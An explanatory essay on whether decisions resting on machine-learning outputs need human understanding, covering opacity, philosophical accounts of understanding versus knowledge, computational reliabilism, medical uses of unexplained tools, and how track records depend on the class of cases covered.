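# Whether AI-assisted reasoning can replace understanding, and how to audit decisions that rest on machine learning

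## Outputs, decisions and the reasons for them

Machine learning software is built by fitting a program to examples, while older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Lenders use machine learning to estimate whether an applicant will repay, hospitals to flag patients who may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and universities to find students who may drop out. Many American judges consult a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial or keep them in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use such scores.

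People who act on the output of a machine learning system often could not have produced it and cannot explain it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much that matters. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the output, the decision based on it and the reasons for that decision as one thing.

### From examples to an output

A machine learning model is in effect a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. To build one that predicts loan defaults, developers collect records of past loans, each with facts about the borrower and whether they repaid it. The training program puts one borrower's facts through the formula, compares the estimate with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then fix the weights and test the model on loans they had held back.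 The model's reliability is the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated class of cases. The formula turns a new applicant's details into a number, such as a 0.31 chance of default.

Nobody chose the pattern behind that number. A typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, too many for anyone to monitor as they change or to read afterwards, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024).

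A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in the same way from enormous quantities of text and produces text as output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns a broad range of information from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. Developers have also trained newer "reasoning systems" to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

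The same work includes two replies to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without intermediate steps wrongly answered "sugar cube" and then fluently justified it line by line, explaining the darkness by the coffee around it. A reasoning system tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean, but its chain of thought contained a bad step. It said the pencil and the candle fit well because height and drowning do not matter to them, which is a reason against both.

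The 0.31 and the riddle answer are both model outputs. A model output is anything a machine learning system returns for a case, whether a number, a label, a recommendation or a written argument. Of these, only the written argument can be checked line by line, and it may not accurately describe how the system reached its answer.

### From an output to a decision

The decision-maker is the person or body that acts on a model's output and answers for the action. If a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.31, a bank may refuse the loan because it wants to limit its losses, has set a ceiling of perhaps 0.20, and expects to lose money on loans above it. That goal, ceiling and expectation all come from the bank, not the model. Another lender, set up to serve people whom banks turn away, could approve the loan on the same estimate.

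How much a decision-maker has to know about causes is disputed. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out that a policy maker considering paying for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether dancing brings rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, since umbrellas have no effect on the weather. They argue that many policy problems resemble the umbrella decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, who studied eight consequential systems in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), reply that they found no such problem among them. Two students may have the same predicted risk of dropping out, one because she is failing and the other because he plans to move to another city, and tutoring will do little to keep him enrolled. A court that sets high bail because a score predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely. Even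 the umbrella decision relies on the causal knowledge that umbrellas keep rain off, though this is too obvious to need stating.

Leaving out causal knowledge can lead to deaths when that knowledge is less obvious. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. Researchers build a model from past records, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

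In an invented example, half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their chance of surviving six months from 20% to 40%. The other half have a 60% chance with or without it. When the hospital treated everyone, 50 patients in 100 survived. Under the new policy, 40 do. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. The model's AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the new policy widens the survival gap that the model predicted.

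The model had estimated survival under the old practice of treating everyone. The hospital needed to know how much treatment changes the probability of survival, p(Y₁ = 1 | X) − p(Y₀ = 1 | X), where X is the type of tumour, Y₁ = 1 means that the patient survives if treated, and Y₀ = 1 means that the patient survives if untreated.

Results from practice are mixed, which fits this account. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts that suggested weak effects or none. The two programmes differ too much for a clean comparison, but good predictions evidently don't guarantee good interventions. Researchers who are hopeful about prediction accept this. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*,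 Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that algorithmic predictions could reduce both crime and the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail, but they add that realising such gains requires clarity about the payoffs and about what would have happened under a different decision.

### Three questions about a conclusion

A conclusion raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether the decision-maker is entitled to believe it, and whether they can justify it to someone else. People often ask one of these and accept an answer to another.

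Suppose a woman asks to borrow her neighbour's car. The neighbour phones his brother, who runs a driving school and has judged drivers reliably for years. The brother says she is careless but gives no details, and the neighbour refuses to lend her the car. The brother has confused her with a former pupil of the same name, so the conclusion is false, although his record gave the neighbour decent grounds for believing it. When she asks the neighbour why he refused, he can only say "my brother told me", which gives her nothing to examine or correct.

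Whether the conclusion is true and whether the neighbour can explain it are separate questions. If the brother had been thinking of the right woman, the conclusion would have been true, but the neighbour would have been no better able to explain it. If the brother had mentioned two collisions last spring, the neighbour could have asked her about them, and she could have told him that she spent the spring abroad. The mistake would then have come to light because the neighbour could give reasons.

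The neighbour showed deference, meaning that he accepted a conclusion because a source asserted it, without weighing the reasons himself. There is a long-running argument about whether a source's reliability, shown by a good record, is enough to entitle him to do so. Even if it is, he would need something more to understand why someone drives badly.

The third question is ambiguous, because the answer to "why?" can be a cause or a justification. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, observes that a person whose credit card application fails wants reasons that could justify the rejection, as well as an account of what caused it. Suppose that her postcode pushed the score over the limit, and that repayments would have taken two thirds of her income. The postcode is an explaining cause, because it led to the decision. The size of the repayments is a justifying reason, because it makes the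 refusal correct, even if nobody at the bank had noticed it.

### Opacity, and to whom

When a machine produces an output, there may be nobody to ask for the reasons behind it, a difficulty that writers on the subject call opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) supplied the usual definition. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The relevant elements are those that bear on whether X is justified in believing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run too fast and through too many steps for any person or group to follow.

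Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, define opacity in terms of arguments. They take a justification to have premises, steps and a conclusion, and they call a process opaque to X when X does not have access to the steps and cannot survey them. Having access means that X can see the steps. Surveying means checking them, which requires a justification of finite length that X can work through in finite time. As worded, the definition requires both failures, though in their discussion either one is enough to leave a person ignorant of the steps.

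Neural networks, the layered models behind most current systems, show why the looser reading is better. Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that all the weights can be inspected, so the mathematics is in that sense fully transparent. Still, nobody can in general translate the weights into terms that concern the borrower or the patient. It therefore makes sense to call a process opaque to a person whenever that person cannot survey the steps that led to its result, even with full access to them.

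Both definitions mention a person, so calling a model opaque is incomplete without specifying to whom. Humphreys notes that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. An engineer who knows how it works can treat its result as a single step. A program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to the same engineer, but it is to most people who run it.

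Opacity also has different causes, which need different remedies. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite a list by the scholar Jenna Burrell that includes secrecy, lack of technical training and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, though they note that its documentation indicates it is not too complex to follow. Its owner could end this secrecy by publishing it. Publication does little for a reader who doesn't know statistics, who would need training or an expert to explain the program. Neither publication nor such help solves the problem of a network with a billion weights, which even its developers cannot follow. All three causes can affect a single loan decision if the bank will not show the applicant the model, the branch officer has the documentation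 but cannot understand it, and the analyst who built the model cannot trace how it produced the score.

Taken strictly, Humphreys's definition makes nearly everything opaque, including a judge's hunch about a witness. Müller answers that people demand some justification from one another, not full transparency, and that they demand more when the stakes are higher.

### What counts as arguing from first principles

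A decision-maker who cannot examine the steps behind an output may still be able to argue for the conclusion in another way. This is usually called arguing "from first principles", but taken literally that is too strict a requirement, because every argument relies on something already accepted. A doctor who recommends a drug, for example, relies on trials she did not run, a blood count from a laboratory and the pharmacology in her textbook.

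In the modest sense, a first-principles argument is one whose premises (facts of the case, accepted theory, rules, values) the decision-maker can support without citing the model output. A loan officer might refuse a loan because the model put the chance of default at 0.31 and the bank's ceiling is 0.20. Without it, nothing supports the refusal, so the 0.31 is an essential output. She could instead refuse the same loan because the applicant earns 2,000 a month and already repays 1,100, the new loan would add 300, and the bank caps repayments at half of income. The score may have prompted her to look, but it is not part of this argument.

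Duede describes scientific work with this structure, in which researchers use a network to find a claim and then justify it "by means distinct from those used to produce it". Mathematicians who study knots suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity, its signature, but had no clear idea what the link might be. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. They identified the three geometric measurements that mattered most to the predictions and framed a conjecture around them. Constructed counterexamples disproved the first version. They then proved a revised version without using the network in any step of the proof. It limits how far twice the signature can be from a new quantity that they named the natural slope.

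Duede's other case, on earthquakes, is less clear-cut. A network predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers then searched known physical quantities and found three that account for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that the revised theory is justified independently of the network, because it agrees with established physics and predicts better than the old theory. He is right to the extent that the researchers tested it against recorded aftershocks. Agreement with the network's predictions would not be independent support, because the argument for the theory would still include the network's output as a premise.

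*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) raises an objection to separating how a conclusion is found from how it is justified. The two are often intertwined in science, and the distinction breaks down for anyone who thinks that reliable methods are what justify beliefs. This is a fair description of laboratories. The modest test is compatible with it, because the test concerns only what would still support a conclusion without the output, however the conclusion came about.

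A reader can test a language model's written argument by checking its evidence and whether the conclusion follows. Suppose the text recommends refusing a loan and cites a clause of the bank's lending policy and three entries in the applicant's bank statements. If the loan officer finds the clause and the entries in the originals, and the refusal follows from them, she can make the argument in her own name, and it no longer matters who or what drafted it. If the clause does not exist, or one step depends on a judgement of character that she has no other way to support, she can justify the refusal only by saying that the model recommended it.

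## What understanding is, and how it differs from knowing the answer

A loan officer who has checked every line of a written argument for refusing a loan can defend the refusal. But she may not know what to decide when the next applicant has an irregular income and the argument no longer applies. She knew why the first refusal was right, but following a finished argument takes less understanding than constructing one.

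In *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, published by Big Questions Online, the philosopher Michael Strevens describes a similar gap from his childhood. He knew that covalent bonds join the hydrogen and oxygen in water, but "covalent" was little more than impressive jargon to him. The fact might have won him a point in a quiz, but he could not have used it to solve a chemistry problem.

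### Six abilities

Alison Hills treats what the boy lacked as a set of abilities. She applied the idea to moral questions in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and developed it in *Understanding Why* (2015). In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she writes p for the truth a person understands and q for the reason it is true. The person must judge correctly that p, and that q is why p. They must also be able, in suitable circumstances, to do six things, some of which involve a similar but not identical truth and reason, p′ and q′.

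Suppose a landlord asks a language model why a bedroom wall in one of her flats is damp every winter. The model correctly explains that cooking, washing and breathing make the air moist. Warm air can contain more water vapour than cold air, so when the air cools next to the cold outside wall, some of its vapour turns to water. The model recommends opening the window for ten minutes twice a day, and the wall dries. Here p is that the wall is damp, and q is that moist air is cooling against it. If the landlord understands why p, she can do the following.

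1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p. A surveyor explains the damp to her, and she keeps up with him.
2. Explain why p in her own words. A tenant thinks that rain is coming through the bricks, and she can correct him without reading the model's answer aloud.
3. Conclude from q that p, or that p is probable. Had she heard about the moist air and the cold wall before seeing the room, she would have expected damp.
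4. Conclude from q′ that p′. She hears that four people slept in a camper van on a frosty night, and she expects water on the inside of its windows.
5. Supply q when given p. She sees the wall again a year later and can say what causes the damp.
6. Supply q′ when given p′. A friend's spectacles mist over when he comes in from the cold, and she works out that moist indoor air is cooling against the lenses.

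With a good memory, she could answer the question about the wall a year later, and perhaps handle the conversation with the tenant. Her memory would not help with the van or the spectacles, because the model never mentioned them.

In July she finds the cellar damp and opens its window, because that worked upstairs. Outdoor air at 28°C and 60% humidity deposits water on any surface colder than about 19.5°C, and the cellar wall is at 15°C, so she makes the damp worse. Opening the window upstairs helped in January because outdoor air at 2°C and 90% humidity falls to about 27% humidity once the room has warmed it to 20°C. She had a correct answer, a correct explanation and a remedy that worked upstairs, but she still chose the wrong remedy for the cellar.

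Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as riding a bicycle, which people acquire by practice and seldom by listening to a description. This doesn't mean the landlord should have avoided the model. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, accepts that testimony gives only knowledge, but questions whether disregarding a reliable source improves anyone's understanding. That seems right for a single case, since ignoring the answer would have left the landlord with a wet wall and no better grasp of the physics, unless she had worked it out herself.

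### Whether understanding is more than knowledge

Paulina Sliwa argues in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that people understand why something is so if and only if they know why. The standard counterexample comes from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father tells his young son so. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. If he knows the same thing as his father, who does understand, then understanding must require something else.

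Sliwa replies that the father and the boy do not know the same thing. The father already knew about frayed cables, electric heaters and insurance fraud, so the news lets him rule out many causes and wonder about those that remain. The boy can rule out little more than that somebody did it on purpose. If he has no idea what faulty wiring is, he knows only that adults call the cause "faulty wiring". On her view, better understanding is simply more knowledge, and testimony can supply it, though how much it supplies depends on what the hearer already knew.

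Sliwa could say that the landlord went wrong in the cellar because she didn't know that the outcome depends on how moist the incoming air is and how cold the wall is. Hills could answer that someone might learn this too and still open the window. Both expect the landlord to fail if she has only one answer to go on. They disagree about whether telling her more would be enough or she would also have to practise.

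Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether luck can leave someone with understanding but not knowledge. Hills imagines a pupil who happens to receive the only accurate copy in a batch of bad history textbooks and learns from it why Stalin was evil. She thinks the pupil understands this without knowing it, because the pupil could so easily have read something false. Sliwa finds it contradictory to say that a surgeon understands why a drug works but does not know why it works. She adds that people readily credit a detective with knowledge when the detective noticed the decisive clue by accident. In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira replies to Sliwa that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. If Hills is right, someone who masters one good explanation from a chatbot that is usually wrong can understand without knowing, though they would still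 have had no way to tell that explanation from the bad ones.

Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can pass on understanding to a prepared hearer. In one of his examples, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, and can say why. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him that they are very intelligent. He immediately understands why he should not eat them, because the new fact fits into reasons he already grasped. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative because what the hearer already grasps contributes significantly to the new understanding. Testimony is predominantly deferential when the hearer contributes little, as when someone who knows nothing about Frida Kahlo is told that she died in 1954.

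In the same way, a builder who has dealt with wet windows for years could read the answer the model gave the landlord and understand the wall at once. But Boyd requires the hearer to trust the speaker, and holds that the new understanding disappears if the trust does. Sascha has only his sister's word that cuttlefish are intelligent. So a person can understand something, in Boyd's sense, while a model output remains essential to their argument until they confirm the fact elsewhere.

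Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls the two camps optimists and pessimists about whether testimony can transmit understanding. Sliwa and Boyd are optimists. For Sliwa, each reliable answer from a machine would add a little to the landlord's understanding, and she could keep asking. For Boyd, her gain would depend on whether the answer connected with something she already grasped. Hills is closer to the pessimists, though she leaves room for teaching. Her *Moral testimony* (2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. A model that asked the landlord to predict what would happen in the cellar, and then corrected her, would be closer to propagation than one that gave her the answer. On all three views, the same output can leave two readers with very different amounts of understanding, so receiving an explanation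 does not show that a decision-maker understands.

### What makes understanding deep

Understanding comes in degrees, and one measure of it is how many questions a person can answer about what would happen if things were different. Hu holds that grasping how p depends on q is the same as being able to answer a series of relevant "what if" questions. Stephen Grimm also ties grasp to reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who knows the physics of damp can say that air at 20°C and 60% humidity deposits water on surfaces below 12°C, and that at 40% humidity the threshold drops to 6°C. They can predict that a wall at 9°C will stay dry if an extractor fan lowers the humidity to 40%, or if insulation warms the wall's surface to 14°C.

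Understanding is also deeper when it leaves fewer assumptions unexplained. The landlord has to accept without explanation that warm air can contain more water vapour. A physicist can derive this from the fact that evaporation speeds up with temperature, so it balances condensation only when there is more vapour in the air. But extra detail does not always help. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) summarises Strevens's view that to understand is to grasp an explanation that gives the causal history of a phenomenon and leaves out whatever made no difference to it. An explanation of damp needs neither the colour of the wallpaper nor the path of each molecule.

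A third sign of depth is being able to apply a principle to other cases. The principle that explains the wet wall also explains fogged spectacles, condensation in camper vans and dew on grass. The philosopher Catherine Elgin looks at a person's command of a whole subject, which includes being able to "draw inferences, raise questions, frame potentially fruitful inquiries" (quoted in Stuart). A person can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. A builder may handle every damp house in the district without being able to say why warm air carries more vapour, while a physicist who can explain this may not know where houses usually leak.

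### Understanding as a skill that someone has earned

The builder would do well under Stuart's own account of what he calls pragmatic understanding. A person has pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their goals, and if they are responsible, in a way that deserves praise, for gaining those skills. Unlike a mere ability, a skill is specific to a task, and a person learns it and can control how they use it. For example, spotting a tumour in an X-ray is a skill, whereas good eyesight is an ability for which nobody earns praise. Stuart thinks that people with such trained vision understand what they see to some extent, even if they cannot explain their method.

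Such a radiologist may be unable to explain a diagnosis in words, which counts against them on Hills's list. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa offers a way to reconcile the two views. He treats a good and correct explanation as the ideal, and judges other kinds of understanding by how well they reproduce what it would provide. On this view, the radiologist understands something, but less than a colleague who finds the same tumours and can also say which features reveal them.

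Stuart applies his account to AI in science, first asking whether an AI system could itself understand. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. He concludes that current and near-future systems cannot understand, because most philosophers of AI deny that such systems can bear responsibility. He contrasts this view with a proposal by Barman and colleagues to measure understanding in both people and machines by their behaviour, including how many correct counterfactual inferences they draw.

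Strevens had a different reason for denying that a machine understood. He argued that Watson, the IBM computer that beat champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, matched words by statistical association and never grasped why its predictions came true. He expected a more versatile version to pass tests of definition and problem-solving, but still denied that it would understand. Present language models answer long series of "what if" questions, so the behavioural evidence that they understand is much stronger than it was for Watson. Stuart's argument avoids this difficulty because it depends on credit, but he also accepts that in very easy cases, such as learning an unfamiliar traffic sign, people can understand without deserving praise. If so, responsibility looks more like a condition for getting credit than a part of understanding.

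Stuart is more convincing about AI as a tool. Scientists who learn to use a model well mainly come to understand the tool, meaning what they can do with it, and only indirectly the thing they study. A biologist may become expert at getting reliable structures from AlphaFold and at recognising when to distrust them, but she doesn't learn from that alone why a protein folds as it does. Stuart also considers AI as a collaborator, which raises the question of joint understanding.

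### Five jobs

Whether a machine can replace understanding depends on what the understanding is for. People use understanding in at least five ways: to reach the right answer, notice a wrong one, handle a new kind of case, give reasons to others, and produce further ideas.

The model reached the right answer about the bedroom wall as well as any surveyor could have, but understanding damp is useful beyond that one answer. If next year the model also blamed condensation for a bathroom patch that appears only after rain, someone who understood damp would notice that the timing is wrong. Understanding also helps with new kinds of cases, such as the cellar in July. It would give the landlord reasons to offer if she tried to charge the tenant for the damage and he replied that the wall was badly insulated. It can also lead to new ideas. Someone who sees that cold surfaces collect water might think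 of putting one in the room on purpose, which is how many dehumidifiers work.

Giving reasons for a decision also takes more than understanding why something is so. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) describes a hedge fund manager who can explain why it would be wrong to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price. He does not treat the wrongness as a reason against doing it, so he concludes that he should. Dishaw argues that this is more than bad motivation by comparing him with a weak-willed manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price but does it anyway. Only the weak-willed manager saw what follows from the wrongness. Likewise, a landlord could know all about condensation and still not see the damp as a reason to insulate the flat.

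The argument that a machine can substitute for understanding runs as follows.

1. Decision-makers need understanding because it leads them to right conclusions.
2. On a stated class of cases, a certain model reaches right conclusions more often than people who understand the subject.
3. If something is valuable only as a means, a better means can replace it.
4. So, on that class of cases, the model's output can replace the decision-maker's understanding.

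The opposing argument starts from Hills's account.

1. A decision-maker who defers to an output need not have the abilities that make up understanding.
2. Without those abilities, they cannot notice a wrong output, handle a new kind of case, give reasons to others or develop the idea further.
3. Decision-makers have to do these things.
4. So the output cannot replace their understanding.

Both conclusions can be true, because the case for substitution concerns one job and the case against concerns the other four. The case for substitution is weak where it assumes that understanding is only good for reaching right conclusions. It also relies on somebody to recognise which cases belong to the stated class, which the landlord failed to do in July by treating a summer cellar as another winter bedroom.

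The case against substitution is weakest in its claim that people without the abilities "cannot" do the other jobs. The landlord needs no physics to notice that a wall is still wet after a month of following the model's advice. Quick, clear results expose many errors, so understanding matters more for detecting mistakes when results are slow, or when a decision hides them, as when a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Machines can also do some of this work. A second model can look for mistakes in the first one's output, and a language model can draft reasons and suggest ideas. The remaining disagreement is over whether decision-makers must have these abilities themselves, or whether having a machine to ask is enough.

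### Understanding shared with a tool

With her phone, the landlord can do nearly everything on Hills's list. She can type in a question about the van, the spectacles or the cellar and get the right explanation. Perhaps she and the phone together understand, even though she alone does not.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers presented the best-known version of this idea, the extended mind, in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and uses it as other people use their memories. They argued that the notebook holds some of his beliefs, because he always has it with him, finds what he needs easily and accepts what he reads there automatically. Stuart discusses a similar idea for laboratories. On one version, skills and responsibility are spread across the people and their instruments, so any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some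 understanding of protein folding. On a more controversial version, the laboratory is an entity in its own right, with skills none of its members has.

Losing an ability along with a tool is weak evidence that a person never had understanding. If the phone's battery dies, the landlord is back where she started, but a mathematician without pen and paper also loses much of what she can do, and few people would conclude that she never understood her subject. The difference is that the mathematician directs the work on the paper and can check each line of it, whereas the landlord gets her reasoning ready-made from the model.

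A better objection applies even when the phone works. In July the landlord opened the cellar window without consulting the model, because she saw nothing that needed explaining. Together, she and the model could answer any question she thought to ask, but she had to think of it first. A humidity sensor that warned her would have solved this problem, though someone would have had to foresee it.

Clark and Chalmers's conditions also fit memory better than understanding. The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind partly because he accepts its contents without question. Understanding helps people notice wrong answers, but a landlord who accepted a model's answers without question would be poorly placed to do so. If she checked the answers first, the model would meet the conditions less well, and she would be using her own understanding to check them.

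Stuart's more modest version avoids this problem because it requires at least some members of the laboratory to have the relevant skills and to be responsible for having them, which is close to the ordinary division of labour. A bank may understand its lending in this sense if its analysts know where the model fails and its loan officers know the applicants. That understanding would still depend on the officers passing unusual cases on to the analysts. If they don't, each applicant is dealing with someone in the landlord's position.

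## When a good track record is enough

The landlord with the damp wall did not understand condensation, but she had a good reason to open the bedroom window if the model she asked is nearly always right about problems like hers. People rely on track records like this every day. Few parents can explain how a digital thermometer works, but they can reasonably rely on one to check whether a child has a fever.

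In the 1970s the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain that process. If the theory also covers machine learning, decision-makers can act on outputs they don't understand, so long as the model is reliable.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He and Formanek first proposed the theory for computer simulations. The rival approach, transparency, justifies an output by tracing the internal steps that led to it, while Durán looks for justification outside the algorithm.

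1. A person has justification for believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it.
2. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs most of the time, over an appropriate range of cases.
3. Evidence about how people built, tested, used and criticised an algorithm can show that it has this tendency, even if nobody can survey its steps.
4. Such evidence exists for some opaque algorithms.
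5. So people can have justification for believing the outputs of some opaque algorithms.

Durán uses "true" to mean adequate for the purpose at hand. Reliability is a tendency rather than a score, so a model that did well on an easy month of cases may have a good record without being reliable. A record is only part of the evidence, and Durán also considers technical performance, scientific practice and public debate.

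Technical performance covers error rates, tests against real data, and whether the programming methods have worked before. A bad history counts against an algorithm. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because its makers had not tested its software properly or built in a backup safety mechanism.

Scientific practice here means how much established knowledge the developers built into a system. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system contained a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a second system that found the same drug from statistical patterns alone. He thinks researchers could not accept its suggestion without clinical trials.

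Public debate includes attempts to repeat a result and arguments over what it means. After the baricitinib announcement, other doctors warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which is dangerous for people with poor immunity. The original researchers largely accepted the warning and continued to study the drug. Durán reports that further laboratory tests supported them.

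Durán uses a notorious study to show why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán describes this as classifying about 95% of faces correctly, though AUC measures how well the network ranks faces. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the photographs. They announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. Durán replies that nothing in criminology connects the curve of a mouth with crime, so nobody is justified in believing the network's outputs.

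This verdict is right, but it makes premise 2 harder to defend. If reliability only means being right most of the time, a network that is right most of the time is reliable, whatever criminologists think. The best way to keep the premise is to treat criminology as evidence about how the network would do on other photographs. For example, if the photographs of convicts and non-convicts had differed in some way unrelated to their faces, the network could have learned that difference and would fail on photographs without it. Durán also doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set. He does not say how to weigh his kinds of evidence when they conflict, so a decision-maker can learn from the theory what to look for but not how much evidence is enough.

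### What medicine does without explanations

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have always worked in a similar way. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. Doctors justify prescribing both drugs on the grounds that they help patients.

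London also points out that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually disproved this. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial with people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than the others, and the researchers stopped the trial early. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is patchy, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can lead to deaths. He would have regulators approve each system only for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

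The alternative to a machine is not always a doctor who understands the case. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to predict and underestimate statistical methods.

His argument is strong against anyone who demands explanations everywhere, but the loss of accuracy he fears is often avoidable. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, cites evidence that simple models that people can read often do as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful data, such as age and blood pressure. With images, designers are more likely to have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. This gives designers a reason to build such systems, since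 an accurate system helps nobody if doctors don't use it, but it doesn't show that the doctors' preference is right.

The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a lithium trial measures what happens to patients who take lithium, while an accuracy test only compares a model's predictions with what happened. The hospital that withheld radiotherapy had an accurate model, but its policy was harmful. London accepts this, and asks for trials that compare patients' outcomes with and without the system. His argument therefore supports deferring to a model only for uses that have passed such a trial, and far fewer models have done that than have scored well on old records.

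### Which cases the record covers

A model's reliability depends on which cases count as the "appropriate range of cases" in premise 2, and a single figure doesn't show which cases were chosen. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 photographs of moles and it is right about 95% of them. It is right about only 350 of the 500 photographs of patients with dark skin (70%), and about 9,150 of the other 9,500 (96.3%). The 95% figure is almost correct for most patients but 25 points too high for patients with dark skin, whose photographs make up 5% of the test and 30% of the errors.

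These numbers are invented, but Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* describes a real melanoma network with this weakness. Its developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones.

A doctor who judges a dark-skinned patient's result by the model's overall accuracy of 95% is using the wrong record. The right record is hard to define, because the patient's age, the mole's location and the camera may matter too. If the hospital keeps narrowing the group by such features, it ends with a single patient, on whom the model is either 100% or 0% reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases to give a steady figure. A measured accuracy of 70% is reliable to within about 4 percentage points with 500 cases, but only to within about 20 with 20 cases.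 Someone still has to decide which features to separate by, and a person who knows how melanoma looks on different skin will choose better. Interpreting the record therefore takes some understanding of the subject, even if nobody needs that understanding to interpret the photograph.

People may not think of the relevant class of cases until an error causes harm. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses NarxCare, software that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Her doctors could have found the mistake by checking her medical history, but the software's overall record gave them no reason to suspect that its scores for pet owners might be wrong.

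A track record also covers only the question the model answered. Durán and London both discuss a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct under current treatment because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but it was a terrible guide to who could safely go home.

Chatbots are the hardest case because they answer questions about anything, with no statement of which kinds of questions their track record covers. A chatbot's score on a law exam is weak evidence of how well it will answer questions about a tenancy dispute in a particular town. The user has to decide what kind of question they are asking and whether anyone has tested the chatbot on that kind.

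### When conditions change

Ariane 5, a European rocket, destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software included a part that had worked on every flight of the earlier Ariane 4. The new rocket reached a higher horizontal speed, which produced a number too large for the space the software reserved for it. This was ordinary software, not machine learning, but it shows how a perfect record can stop being evidence when conditions change. To predict the failure, an engineer needed to know that the software had worked because the speed had always stayed below a limit, not just that it had worked.

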